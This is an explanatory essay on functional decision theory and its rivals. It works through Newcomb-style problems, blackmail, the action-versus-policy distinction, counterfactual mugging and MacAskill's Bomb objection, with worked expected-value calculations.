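Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for such verdicts. Their example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, where an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see that box B is full.

With advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box. They first argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had, without the trouble and expense of doing so. They add that under a correct theory it should be rational to keep using that theory, whereas under CDT it is rational to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational.

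The second argument concerns information. Economists generally hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. Yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, because she would take both boxes if she could see inside them but only one if she couldn't, and the predictor knows this. An FDT agent does not need the blindfold, because she takes one box either way.

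The third argument is that FDT agents end up with more utility. In the paper's example, parents hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse in life. The paper presents this argument as the one that gives the other two their force, so the case for FDT depends heavily on whether its followers do better.

Schwarz replies that among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better. In his view, FDT does better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent receives a letter. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but prefers to test theories by their results across many decision problems, however those problems came about.

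Agents may also be able to get FDT's practical benefits without a new theory. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse blackmail too, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such agents would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier to copy than brains, and often easier to predict.

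### Fair problems

No theory can win in every possible problem, since someone could always give agents $1,000,000 just for following EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

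They admit they have no formal definition of fairness, and they give an example that shows why one is hard to find. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The game seems to meet the informal definition because its rules mention only actions, yet it is clearly unfair to FDT. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that uses a copy of the CDT agent instead. But they do not know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem, or whether one always exists. Until this is resolved, there is a risk of calling a problem unfair just because FDT loses in it.

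Schwarz makes a similar complaint. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box the agent cannot affect.

Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT seems to do worse than CDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, and having them would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent in his place. Defenders of FDT might call this unfair because his existence depended on what his father did. But in Newcomb's problem the million depends on what the predictor did, so they would have to explain why the two cases differ.

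Writers still disagree about how to measure a decision theory's success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and cites both Joyce's defence of CDT and Levinstein and Soares's criticism of it. Sjölander instead measures a theory by how well a population would fare if everyone in it had to follow that theory. Under certain assumptions, a new "personal decision theory" performs best by this measure. Its agents maximise their own estimate of how well each action would turn out for them in particular.

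### *Cheating Death in Damascus*

The shorter paper was published first, but according to MIRI its material came from early drafts of the longer one. A philosophy journal rejected the longer paper after Schwarz, as referee, recommended major revisions. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version of the shorter one in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has already predicted where the man will be, and Death's predictions are never wrong. In the paper's version, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. CDT gives unstable advice because fleeing looks better as the agent grows more confident that she will stay, and worse as she grows more confident that she will flee. Joyce's version of CDT settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, so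 the agent sometimes pays to flee to a city where she knows she will die. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her decision procedure sends her, so she stays and saves the dollar.

A variant called Death on Olympus is harder for causal theorists to answer. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying has some compensation, since she gets to talk to the gods. The payoffs in dollars are:

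| Agent goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

CDT compares the options within each column, because the agent's choice cannot move Death. Olympus is worse than at least one of the cities in every column, and the paper says that every standard version of CDT rules it out. FDT compares only the three cases in which Death and the agent are in the same place. These are worth 0, 0 and 500, so FDT tells her to climb Olympus. EDT gives the same advice, but it also recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Of the three theories, only FDT gives the answer the paper favors in both cases.

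Murder Lesion, one of Soares and Levinstein's cases, is a problem for the argument from utility. The agent can shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. Two thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7, worse than the 0 for holding fire. Soares and Levinstein assume that FDT controls the act only some of the time. When it does, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so FDT shoots because shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

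The paper accepts that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who do not, but attributes this to factors outside an FDT agent's control. Causal theorists say much the same about people who take two boxes and leave with $1,000. So we cannot use average results to choose between the theories without already having a view about what depends on the agent's choice.

### FDT as an umbrella

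These arguments are all against CDT and EDT. Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalization of Dai's UDT and a successor to timeless decision theory, and in 2017 MIRI did not present it as a rival to UDT.

*New paper*, MIRI's March 2017 post announcing the work, explains why MIRI wanted a new name. By then "UDT" could mean Dai's original proposal or UDT1.1 or various approaches based on mathematical proof. MIRI considered the proof-based approaches useful toy models, but not theories that anyone recommended following. It intended FDT as an umbrella that would cover much of what these ideas had in common, make fewer philosophical commitments and be easier to explain. MIRI's researchers tended to hold further views about updatelessness and about probabilities for logical statements. MIRI thought some versions of UDT were perhaps the best concrete theories that captured those views, though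 none was entirely satisfactory.

Equation (4) does not fit this description well, because it needs a graph and Dai's rule does not. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they use graphs because graphs are simple and formal, and that some functional decision theorists do not fully endorse the equations. "FDT" therefore has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it means choosing the output of one's decision procedure that would have the best results, which makes UDT a form of FDT. The narrow sense also requires working out those results by intervening on a node in a graph, which Dai does not endorse.

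## Choosing one action or a whole policy

Dai's 2010 rule for UDT chooses policies, and the FDT equation printed in 2017 chooses actions. People often use this difference to tell the two theories apart, but it doesn't hold for every version. Dai's 2009 rule chooses actions, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies.

Being updateless and choosing a whole policy are separate features, since UDT1 never updates and yet chooses single outputs, but they are easy to confuse. In an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett calls a graph-based form of UDT "a policy-based, or updateless, version of FDT". In the discussion of *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory, one reader thought that UDT computed the best policy in advance by definition, and another replied that the 2009 post contained nothing of the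 kind. Dai had also blurred the distinction by often describing UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs. He assumed that an agent would arrive at that function if it picked the best output each time and allowed for the logical correlations between its copies.

In *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, Issa Rice (writing as riceissa, 2019) groups UDT1 with FDT-action, which search over actions, and UDT1.1 with FDT-policy, which search over policies. Rice gives one problem, posed by Dai in February 2010, that distinguishes the action versions from the policy versions. Rice knew of no problem on which UDT1 and FDT-action would decide differently, and asked readers for one.

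### Two numbered copies

In Dai's problem, Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies have different numbers, 1 and 2. This agent's number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same option, neither gets anything. There are four possible policies:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
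|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

On receiving "1", UDT1 supposes that S(1) is A, then that S(1) is B, and works out what each implies about S(2), rather than comparing these rows. Dai considered two answers. If the outputs always match, both options are worth nothing. If they always differ, both are worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way on receiving "2" and also chooses A, so neither gets the $10 it expected.

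Treating the other copy's output as independent does not help. If r is the probability that the other copy chooses A, then A is worth $10 × (1 − r) and B is worth $10 × r. If the situation looks symmetrical to both copies, they start with the same r. Both choose B if r is above one half and A if it is below. At exactly one half, they are indifferent and break the tie the same way. They therefore get nothing whatever r is. *UDT1.01* similarly describes UDT1 as a player who acts as if it were independent of everyone else's decisions and does not team up with its alternate selves.

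UDT1.1 puts the input aside and scores whole mappings first. In McAllister's notation, the score of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

This is the UDT1 formula with the mapping f in place of a single input and output. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest score and only then applies it to the input, returning f*(X). Here the last two policies in the table tie for the highest score. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose "A on 1, B on 2", the first copy returns A, the second returns B, and each gets $10.

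UDT1 could have succeeded with a different mathematical intuition subroutine. Suppose that on input 1 the subroutine assigns probability 1 to the copies choosing differently if UDT1 chooses A, and to their choosing the same option if it chooses B. On input 2 it does the reverse. The first copy then chooses A, the second chooses B, and both predictions come true. But whoever wrote that subroutine had already decided which copy should take which option, whereas UDT1.1 works out the assignment itself.

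A person might solve the problem by noticing that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. When readers suggested solutions like this, Dai replied that they had missed the point. The right answer is easy to find, but an agent cannot find it by considering logical correlations alone.

### One agent and a coin

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the choice between actions and policies only in two footnotes. In the first, they state that they prefer policies and add that the choice "makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas", though not in any problem in their paper. In the second, they say that, as far as they can tell, the choice matters only in such dilemmas.

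Their calculation for the transparent boxes shows why the paper's own problems do not bring out the difference. The agent has seen that box B is full, so she intervenes on the node for her response to a full box. Her response to an empty box is a separate variable, and she gives some probability q to taking both boxes in that case. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time,

- outputting "one box" is worth $990,000 + $10q;
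- outputting "two boxes" is worth $10,010 + $990q.

The first is larger by at least $979,010 for every possible q. She can decide what to do with a full box without knowing what she would do with an empty one, so choosing the two responses separately does no harm.

This example, which is not from the literature, makes the two responses depend on each other. A single agent sees a coin land heads or tails and then picks A or B. A perfect predictor has already worked out what the agent would do in each case. The predictor pays $10 if the agent would pick A in both cases, $5 if it would pick B in both, and nothing otherwise. The coin has no other effect.

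Suppose the agent sees heads. FDT-action intervenes only on the node for its response to heads and treats its response to tails as a separate node. If r is its credence that it would pick A on tails, then A is worth $10 × r and B is worth $5 × (1 − r), so A is better only if r is above 1/3. On tails, the agent makes the same comparison using its credence that it would pick A on heads. An agent that starts out expecting to pick B will therefore pick B on both heads and tails, which confirms its expectation and earns it $5. An agent that compares whole policies would calculate $10 for A on both, $5 for B on both, and $0 for either mixed policy, so it picks A on both.

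The agent with $5 has accurate beliefs, and its payoff depends only on what it does or would do, so the problem seems fair by the informal test that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem. If decision theories should be judged by their success, as they argue, then FDT-policy is better than the rule they published.

To get both problems right, FDT-action would need a graph that links the responses in one problem but not in the other, and the FDT paper gives no method for deciding when to link them. If the two responses were linked, so that setting one to A also set the other to A, then A would be worth $10 and B $5, whereas the same kind of link between the numbered copies would make both of their options worthless. Policy selection gets both problems right without assuming anything about how one output is linked to another.

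This example contradicts the second footnote unless the predictor counts as another agent. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes come close to counting her as one, for example when they write that an FDT agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. But if she counts, Newcomb's problem and both blackmail problems also have two agents, and in all of them choosing an action gives the same answer as choosing a policy.

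The example works without a predictor. Suppose the agent sees heads on Monday and tails on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, and a machine pays out on Wednesday by the same rule. The agent faces the same payoffs. This is a multi-agent dilemma only if the agent on Monday and the agent on Tuesday are two different agents. Checking whether the best output for one observation depends on the output for another is more useful than counting agents.

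In game theory, the agent with $5 is at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Under action selection, the responses to heads and tails are like two players who share a payoff. "B on both" is an equilibrium because changing either response alone cuts the payoff from $5 to nothing. "A on both" is also an equilibrium, and it pays twice as much. Action selection can settle on either, depending on what the agent initially expects of itself. The numbered copies fail differently because they miss both good equilibria and end up with a pair of choices that either copy could have improved by switching.

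The best policy always passes the action-by-action test. Changing one of its outputs produces another policy, and no other policy scores higher. So an agent that knows it is following the best policy has no reason to depart from it at any single observation, if it scores its options with the same probabilities each time.

Schwarz gives terms for this gap in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. A plan is "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a set of whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if one could rationally follow it at each step. Under the principle he calls Dynamic Consistency, a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. In the Monday and Tuesday case, "A on both" is the only choosable plan, but an agent using FDT-action can implement it only if they already assign a probability of at least one third to picking A on the other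 day.

### FDT-policy written out

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the policy version in words but do not print an equation for it. riceissa reconstructed one in 2019. With the sum over outcomes written as an expected value, it is

(FDT(P, x))(x) = (argmax_π E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = π)))(x)

Here π ranges over policies, and true( ) means supposing that a statement holds, by whatever method. A graph-based version would use do( ) instead. The search returns a policy, and the final (x) applies it to the observation to get an action.

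In May 2026 a reader asked why x appeared twice on the left. riceissa replied, tentatively after so many years, that the agent probably does not need x to choose its policy. The rule would then be

FDT(P) = argmax_π E(V | true(FDT(P) = π))

and the action would be FDT(P)(x).

This correction matters for the numbered copies. If x stays in the expression, the first copy makes a supposition about the policy it picks after seeing "1", while the second copy's behaviour depends on the policy it picks after seeing "2". The agent again has to work out what one choice implies about the other, which is the problem UDT1 could not solve. Without x, both copies determine the value of the same expression, FDT(P). Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote fits the corrected version, since their agent first chooses a policy and then applies it to her inputs.

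In this form, FDT-policy has the same structure as UDT1.1. The two can still score the same policy differently, because UDT1.1 uses M(f, E) to work out what would happen if the agent followed it, while FDT-policy uses a graph.

### The size of the search

A full search through policies is enormous. An agent that observes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible observations. If it has two possible actions, it compares two options when selecting an action, but 2^1,024 options, a number with 309 digits, when selecting a policy.

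McAllister points out that the search does not depend on the input, so the algorithm can do it once, remember f*, and make no further expected-utility calculations. The first search is no smaller, however. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their rule would be intractable for an agent with a realistic model of the world, even when it only has to compare actions. They study the ideal case because they expect limited agents that approximate different theories to show similar strengths and weaknesses. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that nobody could run an ideal decision procedure, but that being able to state one would show a full understanding of the problem.

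These replies defend policy selection as a standard for judging decisions, but don't explain how a real agent could meet it. The examples above provide part of an answer. An agent needs to choose responses together only when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. It can choose the rest one at a time, as in the transparent boxes. It may be hard to tell which responses interact, but in many everyday problems few of them will.

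### Ties between policies

The numbered copies succeed under UDT1.1 only because they break the tie between two equally good policies the same way. Identical deterministic programs do this, for example by taking whichever policy comes first in their list. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose a policy, the copies would pick different options only half the time and average $5 each.

Agents with different programs have no such guarantee, even if they want the same thing. Suppose Omega labels them with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, and each program assigns A to whichever symbol it lists first. If the spade agent's program lists the spade first and the club agent's program lists the club first, both agents choose A and get nothing. They could agree on an order if they could talk or read each other's code, but otherwise each can only guess which order the other will find most obvious.

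Dai offered UDT1.1 as a fix only for agents that share source code and preferences. He concluded that if logical correlations cannot produce a good result even for copies with a common goal, they may never be enough to produce a fair one among agents with different goals. He suggested that designers might have to specify a fair way of merging preferences directly, and find a way to get agents to take part.

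### Whether a policy is the agent's to choose

Barnett defends a theory that combines policies with purely causal reasoning, called policy-based causal decision theory. The agent's graph contains a node for its policy, with an arrow to its act. The agent intervenes on the policy node, and scores an act a by

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_{D,a})) × U(o)

Here Cr is the agent's credence, o is an outcome, and π_{D,a} means "be the kind of agent that takes action a in decision problem D". In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy causes both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

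One might object that an agent does not choose its policy but has one, which determines its acts. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of acts paired with problems, so anyone who can choose an act can choose between the policies that contain it and those that do not. This is a good reply, but it does not show that an agent can choose a whole policy, as UDT1.1 requires. The copy that sees "1" can choose between policies that output A on 1 and policies that output B on 1, but it does not follow that the copy can also choose the output on 2.

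Another objection is that policy selection addresses a different question, because someone already standing in front of the boxes wants to know what to do, not what kind of person to be. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act and uses policies only to evaluate each act.

Policy selection also implies that people should act as they would have committed themselves to acting, and Barnett tests this with a case called Greaves' Gym. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets a $100 discount, but the agent cannot remember whether she did, and assigns probability p to having done so. The best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. But it would be foolish to sign up now just because that plan includes it, since she would lose $50 without the discount. The expected value of signing up is p × $50 − (1 −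 p) × $50, or $100p − $50, so she should sign up only if p is at least one half.

Barnett gets this answer by treating two policies as different only if they prescribe different acts in the agent's current decision. "Sign" and "refuse" are then the only policies, and both leave the chance of a discount at p. A critic could call this ad hoc, because a finer division would bring back "preregister and sign" as a separate option, which would then be the recommended one. Barnett replies that if the agent is uncertain whether she preregistered, the policy she is now choosing did not control whether she did.

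The coarse division makes the search small, but it gives up the main benefit of choosing policies. In the coin example, "pick A on heads" leaves the response to tails open. Barnett counts what an agent has observed as part of the decision problem, so heads and tails are two different problems, and the agent would have to rely on its credence r just as FDT-action does. A full policy would avoid this. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a theory of this kind in 2010. Barnett describes it as choosing a single strategy that covers every decision problem an agent might face. Greaves' Gym does not seem to count against full policies, provided that they cover only choices the agent's present procedure governs. If she made last year's choice in some other way, no policy she picks today includes it.

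Barnett's last test comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has less reason to fear that he will report the getaway car's number plate. Taking the drug seems rational, but the man's actions under its influence seem irrational. A policy-based theorist has to deny that those actions are irrational, since they belong to the best available plan. Barnett accepts this, and adds that the man still needs the drug because this robber, unlike Newcomb's predictor, cannot otherwise tell what he will do.

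Choosing policies does not settle which kind of counterfactual an agent should use. Soares and Fallenstein argued that combining policy choice with causal reasoning is not enough, using a case Barnett calls Retro Blackmail. A researcher obtains an AI agent's source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it always refuses. Soares and Fallenstein held that a causal reasoner would not do so, even when choosing policies, because the modification comes too late to affect the researcher's copy. Barnett answers that the policy node should represent the original source code, which causes both the copy's behaviour and the agent's own. The agent would then modify itself. Even if everyone agreed that agents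 should choose policies, this dispute about where the policy belongs in the chain of causes would remain.

### Choosing before one has thought

UDT1.1 chooses its policy before it looks at its input, but an agent can also learn things by thinking while it chooses. Dai came to see this as a problem for UDT1.1 too. In *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, he describes two UDT1 or UDT1.1 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma once. Both know that agent A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation and that agent B has incomparably more. B may therefore work out what A does while still deciding its own move, a difficulty Dai named "unintentional simulation". Choosing a policy before looking at the input does not prevent this, because B's knowledge of A's move did not come from its input.

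A policy could in principle cover the results of further thinking by treating each possible result as another observation and assigning a response to it. The agent would then need probabilities for the results of calculations it had not yet done, and it would have to stop thinking before it learned those results. Dai's own attempt at a solution, UDT2, appears, according to riceissa, to search through whole algorithms rather than just policies, so the agent also chooses how it thinks. Dai has since said that he is not very happy with UDT2.

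## What each theory does with an observation

FDT-action compares single actions, yet it never updates on what the agent sees. riceissa judges whether a theory is updateless by checking whether its expected-value formula conditions on OBS = x. CDT's formula and equation (4) both search over actions, but only CDT's conditions on the observation. An agent could also do the reverse, comparing whole policies using probabilities it had already updated. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent would give heads a probability of zero after seeing tails. Every policy that pays on tails would then score −$100, so the agent would refuse to pay.

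In equation (4), an observation changes only which node the agent intervenes on, so she uses the same probabilities whether she sees a full box or an empty one.

### The transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares show how this works in the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

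The prediction depends only on how the agent would respond to a full box B. The prediction determines whether the box is full or empty, and therefore whether she acts on that response or on her response to an empty box. The table breaks down the expected values given earlier, where q is the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

| Response to a full box B | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
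|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000 × q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Take both boxes | B is empty: $1,000 × q | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

Taking one box comes out ahead, but 99% of the weight in the second row is on a case where box B is empty, even though the agent can see that it is full.

If she conditioned on what she sees, only the two cases with a full box would remain. Taking one box would then be worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, so she would take both. The predictor's accuracy would no longer matter, because these figures are the same whether the predictor is right 51% or 99% of the time.

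The paper is slightly confusing here, because the formula displayed above the calculation includes the term OBS = full. Taken literally, that formula gives the second pair of figures and tells the agent to take both boxes. But the calculation includes cases in which the box is empty, equation (4) has no such term, and the text says that the agent responds to an observation by switching variables rather than by conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore intend the figures in the table, and the extra term appears to be a slip. (They also print the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

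### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both transparent boxes answer differently in a problem from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and she counts death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents gain nothing by paying, so they would refuse. They therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind.

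An FDT agent in the city intervenes on her response to arriving there:

- paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990;
- refusing is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

She pays. If she conditioned on having arrived, she would compare −$1,000 with zero and refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent. If the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes does give the payoffs from the transparent boxes. They suggest that people answer the two problems differently because the money is vivid in one story and death in the desert in the other, or because refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved the agent's life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust.

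This argument can also be used against FDT. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader called D described, and Schwarz restated, a case with no rescue and no fortune. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that FDT recommends returning the $9, and that she would have given him only $10 if this hadn't amused her. If Fred follows FDT, he compares returning the money, which leaves him with $11, with keeping it, which leaves him with $10. So he returns the $9, although he already has $20 and could keep it all. Someone who pays the driver out of gratitude may not feel inclined to pay Alice.

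### What counts as the observation

These calculations assume that the observation belongs in the input x, not in the agent's probabilities P. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai makes this clear for UDT. The input string represents all of the agent's memories and sensory data, so a coin toss that the agent saw last week is still part of the input today.

The FDT paper is less definite. It defines x as an observation history, which suggests that everything the agent has seen belongs in x. But it also says that the agent's world-model might be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far". In the worked examples, P describes an agent who already believes she is facing Newcomb's problem, which she must have learned somehow. Whoever sets up the problem has put its rules in P and the contents of the box in x.

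The paper does not discuss counterfactual mugging, where the answer depends on whether "tails" is placed in x or in P. If it is in x, P still assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each. The agent intervenes on her response to tails, and Omega's prediction depends on that response. If "tails" is in P, the intervention cannot make heads possible again, because her output does not affect the coin. The intervention still changes Omega's prediction, but no prize depends on that prediction now that heads is ruled out.

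| Where the agent records "tails" | Value of paying | Value of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In x | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| In P | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Suppose the agent sees the coin land on Monday and Omega asks for the money on Tuesday. A UDT agent pays. Equation (4) allows an FDT agent to treat her whole history as x, in which case she pays, or to update P every night and treat only the new day's experience as x, in which case she refuses.

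riceissa lists FDT-action as paying, which assumes that the coin is in x. The same post quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote that accepting FDT does not necessarily commit anyone to some of the ideas about updatelessness and logical prior probability that MIRI, Dai or other supporters of FDT happen to hold. Bensinger added that UDT had some debatable assumptions built in. riceissa was unsure which assumptions these were, and guessed that they involved treating the world as a program or every mathematical structure as real. The place of past observations could be another. Someone could accept equation (4), keep an updated P and refuse to pay Omega, which fits Bensinger's description of FDT as the less demanding theory. But then FDT and UDT would disagree about a well-known problem, and FDT would lose its advantage over timeless decision theory there.

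The boundary matters less for the transparent boxes, because the contents of box B depend on the agent's output. Suppose P already includes the fact that box B is full. When the agent sets her output to "both boxes", she recomputes everything downstream, including the prediction and the contents of the box. If she initially thought she was equally likely to take one box or two, seeing a full box leaves her 99% sure that the predictor was right, and the expected values match those in the table for the transparent boxes. Adding the term OBS = full changes the result because it discards every imagined case in which the box is empty.

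In riceissa's comparison, an agent following timeless decision theory conditions on observations but still pays Parfit's driver. Both are possible because the agent updates first and intervenes afterwards, so she can still imagine being left in the desert, but she cannot imagine that the coin landed heads.

But updating first makes the advice depend on what the agent expected herself to do. Suppose she had been 99% sure that she would take both boxes if she saw that they were full. A full box would then be equally likely to mean that the predictor was right or wrong, and taking both boxes would score $500 more.

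Putting everything in x avoids that problem but requires P to contain sensible probabilities for worlds the agent has long known she is not in. Suppose P gives equal weight to Omega's world and to another world in which an eccentric pays $20,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Paying is then worth $2,475 in expectation and refusing $10,000, so the agent refuses Omega even though she knows the eccentric does not exist. UDT therefore recommends paying only if nothing else in the prior outweighs Omega's offer.

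An agent can also learn of a possibility that P did not include. The LessWrong post *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that such an agent should revise its prior, P, to include the new possibility and reconsider its plan using the revised prior. Ordinary evidence would still go into x and leave P unchanged.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which ignoring what one sees looks disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.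 The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

According to MacAskill, FDT recommends that the agent take Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right. He gives no dollar value for her life, which is needed to check the claim. Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and suppose the predictor simulated the agent's response to seeing the bomb. If that response is Left, the predictor almost always leaves Left empty, and the average cost is L ÷ 10^24. If it is Right, the cost is almost exactly $100. FDT therefore recommends Left when L is below $10^26 and Right when it is higher. Any ordinary valuation of a life is below that threshold, so MacAskill is correct about FDT's advice.

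MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of her situation and of what each action would bring, she should take the action that brings the most. Some Bayesians hold that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but he replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

Bomb is as much a problem for UDT as for FDT. UDT1 and FDT-action both score the response to a bomb with probabilities that have not been updated on seeing one. Choosing whole policies does not help UDT1.1 or FDT-policy, because "take Left whatever you see" costs L ÷ 10^24 on average, while "take Right if you see a bomb, otherwise Left" costs almost $100. Recording the bomb in P would not generally help either, since the bomb depends on the agent's output. (MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs,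 but that objection concerns how an agent identifies its copies and predictors.)

Schwarz had already used the blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory* to raise the underlying objection that FDT can recommend an act the agent knows will leave her worse off than another available act. Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what someone in it should do.

Schwarz also points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act using only scenarios in which the agent never performs it. With a perfect predictor, FDT rates refusing to pay blackmail highly because no letter arrives, which leaves the agent nothing to refuse. Schwarz therefore advised Yudkowsky and Soares to say that the agent supposes "FDT outputs 'refuse' in this problem", rather than that FDT asks what would happen if she refused. This would make the theory clearer, but it would also make it more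 obvious that the agent is assessing something other than the act she is considering.

The LessWrong user dxu answered that the person reading the letter might be merely hypothetical, and that her decision determines whether she is. If she would refuse, she is probably a counterfactual version of herself, whom the blackmailer considered blackmailing but decided to leave alone. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. An agent whom the predictor simulates could reasonably doubt that she is real, since she might be the simulation. But if the predictor uses some other method, there may be no simulated person she could be.

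### Replies to Bomb

MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, and this detail matters. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* considers both cases, one where the simulated agent sees a bomb and one where she doesn't. If she sees no bomb, the prediction depends on how the agent responds to an empty Left box. Her response to a bomb then affects only the rare case in which the predictor has made a mistake, so under UDT she should take Right. The answer is the same under FDT, because no arrow leads from the "bomb" node to the prediction.

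If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person might reason that she should take Right, because taking Left will kill her if she is real, and her choice will make no difference to her if she is the simulation. This reasoning relies on indexical values, which Dai's utility function excludes. The commenter therefore accepts that Bomb is a sound objection to UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values, but not as a theory for an AI designed without them.

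Other defenders accept that the agent should take Left. In comments on the same post, Abram Demski argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one in favor of saving $100 for someone who would take Left. Demski says that objecting to this policy because of the one failure is like objecting to a good bet after losing it. Vaniver, who works at MIRI, compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

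Both comparisons are flawed because the gambler and the passengers can no longer change anything, while the agent can still take Right and live. Defenders can answer that if she is someone who would take Right at this point, the predictor will almost certainly put a bomb in her box. That is true, and it explains why she would want to be someone who takes Left. But it shows that she should take Left after seeing the bomb only if acts should be judged by their expected value before the observation. Demski thinks they should, and regrets that the FDT paper did not say so explicitly. MacAskill does not find this standard compelling.

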